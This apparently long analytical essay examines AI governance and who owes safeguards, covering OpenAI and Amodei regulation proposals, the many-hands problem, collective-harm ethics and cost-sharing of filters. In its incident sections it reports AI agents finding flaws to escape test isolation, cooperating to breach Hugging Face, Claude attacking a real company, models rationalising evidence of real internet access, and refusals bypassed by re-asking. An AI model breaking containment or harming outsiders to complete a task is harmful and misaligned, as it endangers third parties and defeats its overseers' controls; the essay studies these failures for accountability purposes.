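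Amodei's November essay proposes legislation. According to Mynavi News's summary, companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, not just before release. They would also have to accept official testing and audits and let in independent evaluators. Regulators could block a model whose safeguards didn't match its capabilities. A company would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, so that people had time to study the new model. Ordinary liability would still apply, so a company that followed every rule could have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness.

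In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let companies be careful without falling behind rivals. For the first threshold, OpenAI would ask whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour.

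OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words (or parts of words) that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

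Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that takes little computing power to calculate. But companies' figures would be comparable only if they used the same secret test text and allowed for the different ways their models divide words. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. And a model that has never read dangerous biology could have nearly the same perplexity as one that has. OpenAI accepts that other tests would be needed. It has decided to publish its own perplexity over time, which would make its progress easier to check but might also show rivals how close they are to catching up.

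Critics disagree about whether such rules are too strict or too lenient. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei does not say how to control officials who can block models. He also thinks that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. These objections support limiting regulators' powers and publishing their decisions. They are less persuasive against the waiting period, which would mostly slow the leading companies.

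In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) thinks Amodei's plan doesn't go far enough. He expects making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Common rules for American companies would help a careful one compete with its American rivals, but a company could still cite foreign rivals as a reason not to adopt a safeguard.

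Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls his company's proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. One important detail is what happens when a developer crosses a threshold without the required safeguards. Under its 2025 clause, OpenAI could respond by lowering its own safeguards. Unless the rewritten framework removes or narrows that clause, one developer's violation could weaken the thresholds even for OpenAI, which proposed them.

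## Who owes the safeguard when many people and firms share the work

It is usually clear which company released a model without a safeguard, but it can be much harder to tell who inside that company, or among the firms it works with, should have supplied it. In 2026, for example, AI models under test broke into several real organisations because the test networks were not properly sealed off from the internet. Several people and firms could have checked whether the networks were sealed.

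### Three ways responsibility gets lost

In a 1980 article, the political scientist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of deciding who is morally responsible for the result when many government officials contribute to a decision. He preferred to judge each official by her own contribution and by whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top regardless of what that person could have known, and he rejected blaming everyone equally regardless of who pushed for the policy and who objected.

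Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in a 1996 article, "Accountability in a Computerized Society". One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing some of them. Earlier machines had hardware that blocked such overdoses, but in the Therac-25 the manufacturer relied on software for much of this protection. Programmers, managers and hospital staff all had some part in the overdoses. Nissenbaum also warned against using the computer as a scapegoat, which any company may be tempted to do when its model does something unexpected.

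The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues define the problem of many hands more narrowly in their 2015 book on the subject. It exists only if a group is responsible for an outcome and no individual member is, so difficulty in finding the culprit isn't enough. Van de Poel also separates blame for what has happened from responsibility for seeing that something gets done, so a person can take on a repair without admitting fault.

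Responsibility can get lost because of three different gaps:

- Knowledge. One engineer knows that a test machine can reach the internet and another knows that the model on it will be hacking, but nobody knows both.
- Control. An engineer sees the danger but can close only one of several routes to the internet, and other people control the rest.
- Task. The developer thinks the testing firm has closed the connection, and the testing firm thinks the developer wants it open.

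People can be excused for omitting a safeguard if they lacked knowledge or control that they could not reasonably have gained. Confusion about whose task it was is a much weaker excuse, because each side knew enough to ask the other.

### OpenAI's own test

Security researchers have long studied viruses on machines cut off from other networks, so isolation was already available to AI companies. Isolation matters especially in a hacking test, because the developer switches off some of the model's usual safeguards to find out what it can do.

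OpenAI set up and supervised the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, presumably at its own expense. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test machines could fetch software through an internal service, and the models found previously unknown flaws in that service that let them reach the internet. In May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages through the service, as well as some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. In early July the service crashed, and investigators found that someone had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

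OpenAI attributes the breach to the unknown flaws and to unexpected cooperation among the agents. It adds that the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' messages, and that in hindsight some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

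The unknown flaws are a fair excuse for what happened in May but a poor one for resuming the tests in July, because OpenAI knew by then that models could take over the service separating them from the internet.

This was mainly a gap in knowledge, since the team in May, the responders in June and the leaders each had only part of the information. But OpenAI decides how its departments share information, so a gap between them doesn't excuse the company. It is harder to say whether any one employee was to blame. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision of 27 June, which matters a great deal in judging who should have acted.

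### The tests at Irregular

Other break-ins happened in tests that involved Irregular, a security company that builds simulated networks for AI models to attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says Irregular was hired to help test Anthropic's models, and Irregular calls the developers its customers, so the developers presumably paid it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Irregular supplied the simulated network and chose a fictional company as the target. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access. In four runs, Claude found a real company with the same name as the target and attacked it, reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. It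 later found another incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

| Test | Who designed it | Who set up the network | Who supervised it | Who presumably paid | What the developer blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's in-house test | OpenAI | OpenAI, partly with another firm's software | OpenAI | OpenAI | Unknown flaws, cooperation among agents, and controls that needed strengthening |
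| Anthropic's tests | Irregular, with a prompt from Anthropic | Irregular | Both could read the records, and neither noticed in time | Anthropic | A misunderstanding with Irregular, and later also its own security and its models' behaviour |
| Meta's test | Irregular | Irregular | Not disclosed | Meta | Irregular's misconfiguration |
| Google's test | Irregular | Irregular | Not disclosed | Google | Unintended internet access, not misbehaviour by the model |

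Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence and had overlooked outside evaluations in particular. It also faulted its models for explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

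Meta was less forthcoming, and a spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google said it hadn't needed to announce its model's three break-ins because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The model did stop by itself each time, but in one case it had already guessed a password and entered a real company's system, which the isolation should have prevented.

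Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that developers' tests typically have to be finished within 48 to 72 hours. A developer that set such a deadline shares the blame for the rush. But Irregular accepted the work. It also concedes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, so it can't defend itself by claiming that isolation was unproven or unavailable.

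Isolation isn't always the right safeguard. In a test that began on 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access because real attackers have it too. Some models went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute hadn't explicitly told the models how they could use the internet, but its monitoring detected the problem on 28 July and it contained the activity within about an hour. A tester that deliberately leaves the connection open owes outsiders clear limits on the models and close supervision instead. The institute didn't set clear limits, but it supervised its test much better than Anthropic and Irregular, which overlooked the January incident for months.

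### Who owed the isolation

All three grounds for a duty apply to the tests at Irregular, though not equally. On the argument from harm, both firms owed it to the organisations that the models attacked to keep the tests isolated. The developer supplied a model with reduced safeguards, Irregular supplied the open connection, and the organisations had never agreed to take part. The argument from rescue supports the same duty, because either firm could have tested the connection in minutes. The argument from role mostly supports a duty that Irregular owed its customers, who relied on its expertise, since the hacked organisations had relied on neither firm.

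So this wasn't a problem of many hands in van de Poel's sense, at least between the firms. Two parties were responsible, not none.

Meta and Google could fairly reply that there is often little point in hiring an expert if you have to check everything it does. A homeowner, for example, doesn't have to inspect an electrician's wiring. But a company that hires a demolition firm should ask whether the building is empty, because a mistake could kill people who had no say in choosing the firm. Similarly, a developer that sends out a model to practise hacking should ask for proof that the network is closed.

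### What people do when others could act

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested whether people are less likely to help when others could help too. Students in New York sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. Each heard what seemed to be another person having a seizure, but was actually a recording. Of the students who thought only they could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31% among those who thought four others were.

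The victim needs only one helper, though. If the other listeners had been real and had all acted independently, the chance that somebody went for help would have been 85% with one listener, 1 − 0.38² ≈ 86% with two and 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84% with five. The victim would have been about equally safe in each case. A company that adds reviewers to a test may likewise gain less protection than it expects.

In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of bystanders reduced helping by about 0.35 standard deviations on average, a fairly modest effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, possibly because people recognise them more easily. An open network connection doesn't look like an emergency, so engineers may be more likely to leave it to each other than these averages suggest.

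Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech (2020) studied how people act when they doubt that their choice will matter. As in Falk and Szech's earlier experiment, participants could take €10 or save a mouse. Some decided alone, and others decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if anyone took the money. People in groups were significantly more likely to take it, largely because they didn't expect their own choice to be decisive. That expectation was reasonable, because if 45.9% of people take the money, as in the individual version of the earlier experiment, the chance that all eight refuse is 0.541⁸, or about 0.7%.

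When any one person can prevent a harm, nobody can say beforehand that their own care would be pointless. Nobody at Irregular had that excuse, because the hacked organisations would have been safe if just one person had checked the connection and closed it. In the mouse experiment, by contrast, the mice survived only if everyone refused the money.

### What employees owe

"Excuses, Excuses", a 2025 article by Griffin, Green and Welie in *AI and Society*, catalogues the many excuses available to individual employees who develop AI. Several familiar excuses could come up at the company that left out its weapons filter.

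An engineer on the billing team doesn't have to build or run a safety filter, because that isn't her job. But if she learns that the filter is off, she should tell someone who can turn it on, since doing so takes very little effort.

An engineer whose manager tells him to remove the filter might say that a colleague would do it if he refused. In a similar example the philosopher Bernard Williams gave in 1973, George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job developing chemical weapons. If he turns it down, someone more enthusiastic will take it. A person who cares only about results should apparently accept, but Williams thought this ignored George's special responsibility for what he himself does. The engineer also has a weaker case for complying than George has for accepting, because the engineer has no plan to make the result less harmful. And refusing may achieve more than he thinks,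 since the manager would then have to explain the order to someone else.

In January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Boisjoly didn't control the launch, but he had used the influence he had. An employee isn't to blame merely because her warning fails. Her duty is usually to clearly warn people who can act, and not to help hide the danger if they ignore her.

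Fear of losing a job can excuse some silence, particularly for a junior employee whose visa depends on her employer. It is a weaker excuse for a senior researcher with other offers. California's SB 53 also weakens this excuse by prohibiting large developers from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks. Resigning is a much greater sacrifice than reporting. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic saying that the industry had put competition ahead of safety, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. His resignation may be admirable, but it would be too much to require the same of everyone who disagrees with a release. A company that loses its most worried employees may also become less careful.

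The on-call staff at OpenAI are a harder case. They knew that agents in a hacking test were using an internal service in ways nobody had intended, and stopping the test would probably have done little harm. Their advice looks like a mistake, but suspicious activity is normal in a hacking test, as Irregular points out, so they could easily have thought this was part of the exercise. Their managers were better placed to decide in advance which alerts should stop a test. If the managers hadn't done so, they deserve more of the blame than the on-call staff.

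### Three ways to assign the duty

A company can name one person who must make sure the safeguard is in place. Since 2016 British banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, regulators can penalise her unless she took reasonable steps to prevent it. Similarly, someone could be required to sign a statement before an AI test that the network is closed, which would address the confusion over whose task it is. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward criticises Irregular's account partly because it doesn't name anyone responsible for the repairs.

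The person named as responsible needs enough authority and time to delay the test. Otherwise, naming her only gives others someone to blame. Naming her can also make everyone else less careful, which matters if she is ill or wrong.

Another remedy is a joint duty that each party owes in full. Two lifeguards who both ignore a drowning swimmer are each fully at fault. An English court applied a similar principle in *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), where photographers hired by a company to take pictures inside a cinema set fire to a curtain with their flash powder. The court held the company liable to the cinema's owner because it had commissioned dangerous work, even though the photographers had caused the fire, and allowed it to recover the money from them. Later English courts have applied this rule narrowly, but it is a good model for hacking tests because the victim doesn't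 have to work out which firm made the mistake.

Joint duties can fail if each party is less careful than it would be alone. Suppose a developer and a tester each have a 90% chance of noticing an open connection. If they check independently, both miss it 1% of the time. But if relying on each other lowers each one's chance to 60%, both miss it 16% of the time, compared with 10% for one careful checker.

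A third approach gives the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accident law in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In the Irregular case, the firm that built the network could probably close it most cheaply. The developer could more easily control the instructions in its prompt, and both could read the records afterwards.

Taken alone, this approach can give the wrong answer. Some of the hacked organisations had weak passwords, and changing a password may be even cheaper than checking a test network. But a burglar can't defend himself by pointing out that the victim could have locked the door. An organisation has good reasons to protect itself, but it doesn't owe a stranger a duty to guard against the mistakes of the stranger's AI model. The search for the cheapest precaution should therefore cover only the parties that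 create the danger or have accepted some responsibility for it.

The three remedies work best together. The party that can act most cheaply should do the work, and a named person there should be accountable for it. Whoever delegates the work should still have to verify that it was done. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers nearly do this. Testers must confirm before every evaluation that the network is closed, and a monitor must stop any run that exceeds its limits. Anthropic says it follows the same rules itself. The rules would be stronger if each firm also had to name the person who confirms the check.

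### From the model maker to the finished product

The same questions come up after a model's release. Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model, a cloud company hosts it, and a start-up uses the hosted model in a homework app for teenagers. Each firm knows and controls different things.

| Firm | What it knows best | What it controls | Safeguards it can usually supply most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
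| Model maker | How it trained the model and what its tests found | The model until release | Filtering training data, testing for dangerous abilities, publishing known weaknesses |
| Host | Requests across many customers' apps | Which requests its servers answer | Screening for weapons requests, closing abusive accounts |
| App builder | Who its users are and what the app is for | The app's instructions, features and tools | Age limits, crisis lines, limits on what an agent may do |

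The host should usually screen for weapons requests. If a screening system cost $200,000 and 500 app builders each set up their own, they would spend $100 million, whereas the host could build one for all of them. A small app builder is also less likely to recognize a dangerous chemistry question. But the host may not know that an app's users are teenagers, so the app builder has to supply the crisis line or tell the host that one is needed.

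Firms often try to settle by contract who owes a safeguard. A model maker's terms may make the app builder responsible for all safety. Such terms can transfer a task, but only if the app builder knows about the danger and has the means to deal with it. A start-up can't filter the training data of a model that another firm has already trained. The EU's AI Act helps app builders know more by requiring makers of general-purpose models to tell them about the models' abilities and limits, but it exempts many open-weight models unless they pose systemic risk.

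The model maker also has to consider whether the next firm will do its part. If it knows that many hosts won't screen requests, it can't defend an open-weight release by saying that they should. It should then do more before release, or not release the parameters. The company that left out its weapons filter has even less reason to shift responsibility to others, because it both made and hosted its model.

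## What one developer owes when protection depends on the whole industry

A developer can agree with its contractors and customers on who runs a safeguard, but it has no say over its rivals' models. A rival without a weapons filter may help people whom the developer refuses. The developer might then doubt that it is obliged to run a filter that achieves so little by itself. People who refuse vaccines can have a similar doubt, and philosophers have given several answers to it.

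### Vaccination and herd immunity

An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Epidemiologists write R₀ for the number of people one case would infect if nobody were immune. If a share v of the population is immune, one case infects about R₀(1 − v) people, which is less than 1 when

v > 1 − 1/R₀

Estimates of R₀ for measles usually range from 12 to 18. At 15, the threshold for herd immunity is 1 − 1/15, or about 93% of the population immune. Two doses of vaccine protect about 97% of people, so about 96% of the population would need both. Herd immunity also protects babies too young for the vaccine and people whose immune systems are too weak for it.

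In a city of a million, one person's vaccination raises coverage by 0.0001 percentage points, so she can argue that her choice won't determine whether the city has herd immunity. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) defines a collective harm case as one where things get worse if enough people act in a certain way, but no single act makes a difference.

Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu (2018), in *The moral obligation to be vaccinated*, argue that she must get vaccinated anyway. They extend the duty of easy rescue from individuals to groups. A group that can achieve herd immunity ought to do so if the cost is small both overall and for each member. Fairness then requires each member to accept a share of the burden, even if the group would succeed without her. This differs from the usual complaint about free-riding. Suppose a town has herd immunity to measles but not to HPV,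 a virus that can cause cancer. A resident can free-ride only on the measles immunity, but on this argument she ought to get both vaccines.

The main objection is that such a duty could require pointless acts. The philosopher Mark Navin holds that a person has a duty of fairness to contribute to herd immunity only if most of her community does. Giubilini and colleagues answer that getting vaccinated always has some point, since it makes her less likely to infect someone. They also compare vaccination to paying taxes, which a person might still owe if most of her neighbours evade theirs. But they admit that this duty would be quite weak, and would get weaker as more people defaulted.

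Jessica Flanigan argued in 2014 that refusing a vaccine is like firing a gun into the air in a city. The bullet will probably hurt nobody, but the shooter has no right to expose people to that risk. The usual reply is that herd immunity makes the risk from any one refusal very small. *Kantian political philosophy, coercion, and public health* adds that the harm is mostly indirect. One refuser seldom infects a vulnerable person directly, but several together keep the disease circulating until it reaches someone vulnerable.

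Jason Brennan argued in 2018 that people must keep their hands clean by not taking part in collective harm, even when the harm will happen anyway. His argument doesn't depend on the size of the risk. *COVID-19 Vaccination Policies* describes his example of ten snipers who are about to shoot an innocent child. You can't save the child, but it would still be wrong to join them. An obvious objection is that someone who skips a vaccine hasn't clearly taken part in collective harm, especially if she never catches the disease. *An Argument for Compulsory Vaccination* raises a different doubt, about whether a state may enforce clean hands when doing so prevents no harm. This doubt matters less to someone deciding what she ought to do.

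These objections are weaker when applied to AI developers. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one company's choice is much more likely to matter than the choice of one resident among a million. A company that releases a model also takes part in what people do with it more clearly than an unvaccinated person takes part in an epidemic. The reply to Flanigan can also be reversed. Someone who refuses a vaccine is less dangerous when others are vaccinated, because she is less likely to catch the disease, but an unfiltered model becomes more dangerous when other companies use filters, because the people they refuse will go looking for it.

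### How safeguards combine

Suppose five developers have equally capable models and equal numbers of users, and the public can expect to lose $50 million a year if none of them adopts a certain safeguard. How much of this loss one developer can prevent depends on the kind of safeguard. The table shows the total loss prevented, in millions of dollars a year, as more of the five adopt the safeguard.

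| Safeguard | 1 firm | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes for tests | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Marks in text, useful only if four firms use them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Weapons filters, if misusers never give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Weapons filters, if a fifth of misusers give up after each refusal | 2.0 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 50 |

Each company's tests endanger outsiders separately, so each company's sandbox prevents $10 million of loss whatever the other four companies do. Protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, is similar because it mostly protects the developer's own users. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against one of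 Nvidia's open-weight models 94.3% of the time. Better protection would make users of that Nvidia model safer even if no other company improved.

Marking AI-generated text may be useful only if enough developers do it. Suppose social media platforms will install a detector only if at least four of the five developers mark their text. One developer's marking then makes a difference only if exactly three of the other four mark theirs. If each of the four does so independently with probability q, the chance of this is 4q³(1 − q). At q = 0.75 the chance is 42%, so marking prevents an expected $21 million of loss. At q = 0.95 it prevents about $8.6 million, and at q = 0.2 only $1.3 million. If marking costs $5 million a year, Hand's formula requires it in the first two cases but not at q = 0.2. But a developer can ask its four rivals what they plan to do, and its own announcement may change their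 plans.

Filters can depend much more on every developer adopting them. If there are five developers and every misuser keeps trying models until one helps, filters at four developers prevent nothing, and adding the fifth prevents the entire loss. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a similar problem in 1983, on an imaginary island where each resident builds a section of the sea wall and the lowest section determines whether the island floods.

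Real misusers are probably less persistent, so the last row of the table assumes that a fifth of them give up after each refusal. It also assumes that filters never fail and that misusers try the models in random order. The first company to add a filter then prevents $2 million of loss, and the last prevents nearly $34 million. If each filter costs $5 million a year, Hand's formula doesn't require any of the first three companies to add one, but the British test requires all three to, even with a factor of 3. The last company without a filter has by far the strongest duty, because its model undoes most of the protection the others paid for. It can't defend itself by saying that the other four already protect the public.

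### "Someone else will supply it"

A company whose rival has no filter may still say that its own filter makes no difference. Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 article, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, explains that Glover took the consequentialist view that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference, but he thought people often reach that conclusion too quickly.

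One mistake he described is a size illusion. A donor who can't end a famine may wrongly infer that her money would help nobody, when it could save someone's life. A developer makes the same mistake if it reasons that one filter can't stop anyone from misusing AI because it can't stop everyone.

People also tend to ignore effects that are too small to notice. In Glover's best-known example, which Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells, bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they notice that each plate holds 100 beans and that nobody would miss one, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from anyone. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the total harm. A developer whose unmarked text adds imperceptibly to the confusion online is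 in the same position as each bandit. But the example doesn't show that a developer is responsible when its users could get exactly the same weapon instructions elsewhere.

Derek Parfit addressed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person changed whether he died, but together they killed him. Parfit thought an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. If two of the five developers have no filter and misusers never give up, neither developer could prevent any loss by adding a filter alone, but together they could prevent $50 million of it. On Parfit's view, neither can cite the other's omission to show that its own was harmless. His view gives less guidance to a developer that is certain the other will never add a filter. It seems wasteful to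 spend $5 million a year on a filter that prevents nothing, though the developer should at least tell its rival that it is willing to add one.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues from probability instead. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Each purchase has about a 1 in 25 chance of triggering another order, which kills 25 more chickens, so on average, buying one chicken causes one death. Julia Nefsky replied the same year that not every collective harm has thresholds like this. Mark Budolfson added that a customer may know that suppliers routinely waste some stock, so that her purchase almost certainly triggers nothing. Both criticisms matter less in an industry with five main developers, because a company can often find out which of its rivals have a filter and doesn't need to rely on an average.

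Politicians defend arms sales with the same excuse. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen quotes Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, on British tear gas that the police had used on protesters in Hong Kong. Hammond called its origin "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought tear gas from the United States. Christensen points out that the existence of other sellers isn't enough to support this excuse. A seller also has to know whether the others could supply the same quantity at the same time, and at what price. If the seller's own offer is cheaper, the buyer can spend the savings on more weapons.

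A developer that leaves its filter off because the filter would make no difference should have checked whether another model gives equally good help, as soon and as cheaply, to people with equally little skill. It should also be willing to act if the answer changes. Christensen distinguishes sellers who go ahead only when they expect to make no difference from sellers who would go ahead regardless. A developer of the first kind would watch its rivals and turn on its filter as soon as their filters made its own useful. If a developer has no plan to do this, it is hard to believe that the lack of effect is its real reason.

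Even a careful developer of this kind may be acting wrongly. Christensen describes a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros in which a soldier is about to kill a villager but offers a traveller some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager will die either way, but it is surely wrong for the traveller to kill him for jellybeans. A developer that leaves out a filter doesn't intend anyone's death, so its conduct isn't as bad, but it too would be profiting from other people's willingness to do harm.

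### Delay, effort and the gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models without filters make the excuse more plausible, but they are behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a general index on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a level that a closed model reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

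The gap seems to be larger for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in October, put it at 6 to 7 months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. These estimates depend on the tests, and *how far behind are open models*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. None of these figures measures how well a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the gap that matters most to the company in the opening case is unknown.

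A delay of a few months can be valuable. Suppose the newest closed models can help with attacks that would cause $50 million of expected harm a year. If all of these models have filters and open-weight models catch up in 93 days, the filters prevent about 93/365 × 50 ≈ $13 million of harm. If catching up takes six and a half months, they prevent about $27 million. AISI also describes the gap as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. But the delay depends on every leading closed developer, because it ends as soon as one of them releases an unfiltered model.

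One developer's safeguards also protect people because switching to another model takes effort, even when open-weight models already have the abilities being blocked. Since 1998, British shops have been allowed to sell paracetamol only in small packs. Anyone who wants more can walk to another shop, yet Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated in 2013 that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales had fallen by 43% in the 11 years after the change. Someone in a crisis often doesn't go to the second shop. A filter might similarly stop an angry person who asks a chatbot about poisons.

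An organised group would be much more persistent and wouldn't find it very hard to switch models. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with one leading open-weight model and $85 with the closed models it compared. When another open-weight model refused a task, the testers usually got past the refusal by asking again. The effort of switching is therefore a good reason to filter requests from impulsive or unskilled people, but for capable groups the better reason is that filtering delays them.

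### When others don't do their part

Some safeguards need shared funding, and some companies may refuse to contribute. Suppose five equally rich developers ought to fund a service that warns all of them about dangerous accounts. It costs $10 million a year, so each owes $2 million, but three refuse to pay.

The philosopher Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that a person's duty to help others doesn't grow because other people neglect theirs. On this view, the two remaining developers still owe only $2 million each, even though $4 million isn't enough to pay for the service. If they must also cover the other developers' shares, they owe $5 million each. Murphy's view has some appeal because it seems unfair to charge careful companies more than twice their share while their careless rivals pay nothing.

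Doing only your fair share is wrong in some simple cases, though. Suppose you and another adult are walking past a pond where two children are drowning. You pull out one child, and the other adult leaves. You have done your share, but it would be terrible to let the second child drown for that reason. You have a complaint against the adult who left, and perhaps a claim to compensation, but the child did nothing unfair to you. Anja Karnein and Zofia Stemplowska have both argued that people can owe more than their fair share.

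This seems right, as long as the extra burden stays moderate. Two rich developers could owe $5 million each for the warning service, but a start-up could not owe that much if paying it would cause bankruptcy. Murphy's limit applies to helping people, not to avoiding harm. If a developer's own tests endanger outsiders, it has to seal off those tests however badly its rivals behave.

With many safeguards, a company can't directly make up for what others fail to do. Giubilini and colleagues note that nobody can do more for herd immunity than get vaccinated or vaccinate her children. Similarly, a developer can't switch on a filter in a rival's model, but it can make the filter cheaper for the rival, promise to act if others do, and support a law that binds all developers.

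### What a firm can do about the others

Sharing a safeguard can change what rivals owe. Suppose a weapons filter costs $5 million a year, of which $4 million goes on design and testing and $1 million on running it. If one developer publishes its design and test results, a rival might need to spend little more than $1 million. The rival's filter would prevent $2 million of loss even if it were the first one switched on, so under Hand's formula the rival would now be required to use it. A developer that shares its work may therefore protect more people through its rivals' models than through its own.

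Volvo did something similar with the three-point seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. It began fitting the belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent for free. The belt works just as well in a rival's car, and Volvo could protect the people in those cars only by sharing the patent. SawStop, by contrast, promised to give up one of its patents only when a rule requiring the technology took effect.

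A developer may fairly charge a licence fee for a safeguard if the fee is low enough for rivals to adopt it. It should not publish details that would help attackers, but it can often share them privately with other developers. If it keeps a safeguard secret just to make its own product look safer, it puts sales ahead of the safety of its rivals' users and anyone else their products might harm. That is hard to justify if the company claims to care about public safety.

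When a safeguard works only if enough companies use it, a developer can commit to using it on the condition that others do too. For example, it could promise to mark its text once three of its four rivals promise the same. If they don't, it loses almost nothing. Governments used this method for the Paris Agreement on climate change, which took effect only after at least 55 countries producing at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined.

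A developer that promises to adopt a safeguard only if others do should make that condition no stricter than necessary. If four developers are enough, a company that waits for every developer in the world is setting a condition it can expect to go unmet. The company in the opening case has already built its filter and would pay only to run it, so it should switch the filter on now and save its conditional promises for safeguards that work only if other developers adopt them too.

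Voluntary promises are least reliable when one holdout can undo everyone else's work and earn money by doing so. Despite Volvo's generosity with its seat belt design, only about 14% of Americans wore seat belts in the early 1980s, although belts had been standard equipment for years. Use rose sharply after states began to require it. A developer that can't protect the public alone therefore has a duty to support common rules. It can give legislators its evidence on what works and what it costs, and it should not lobby against a reasonable rule that it would follow if its rivals did. It may still oppose a bad rule, such as a law requiring a filter that tests have shown to be useless.

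Rules also have to cover the models that misusers would turn to. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks does not seem to cover open-weight models so far. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that Congress grant leading American developers the antitrust protection they have requested so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The evaluators would have to test each model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. Otherwise, developers could cooperate on security while still releasing models that misusers could turn to instead.
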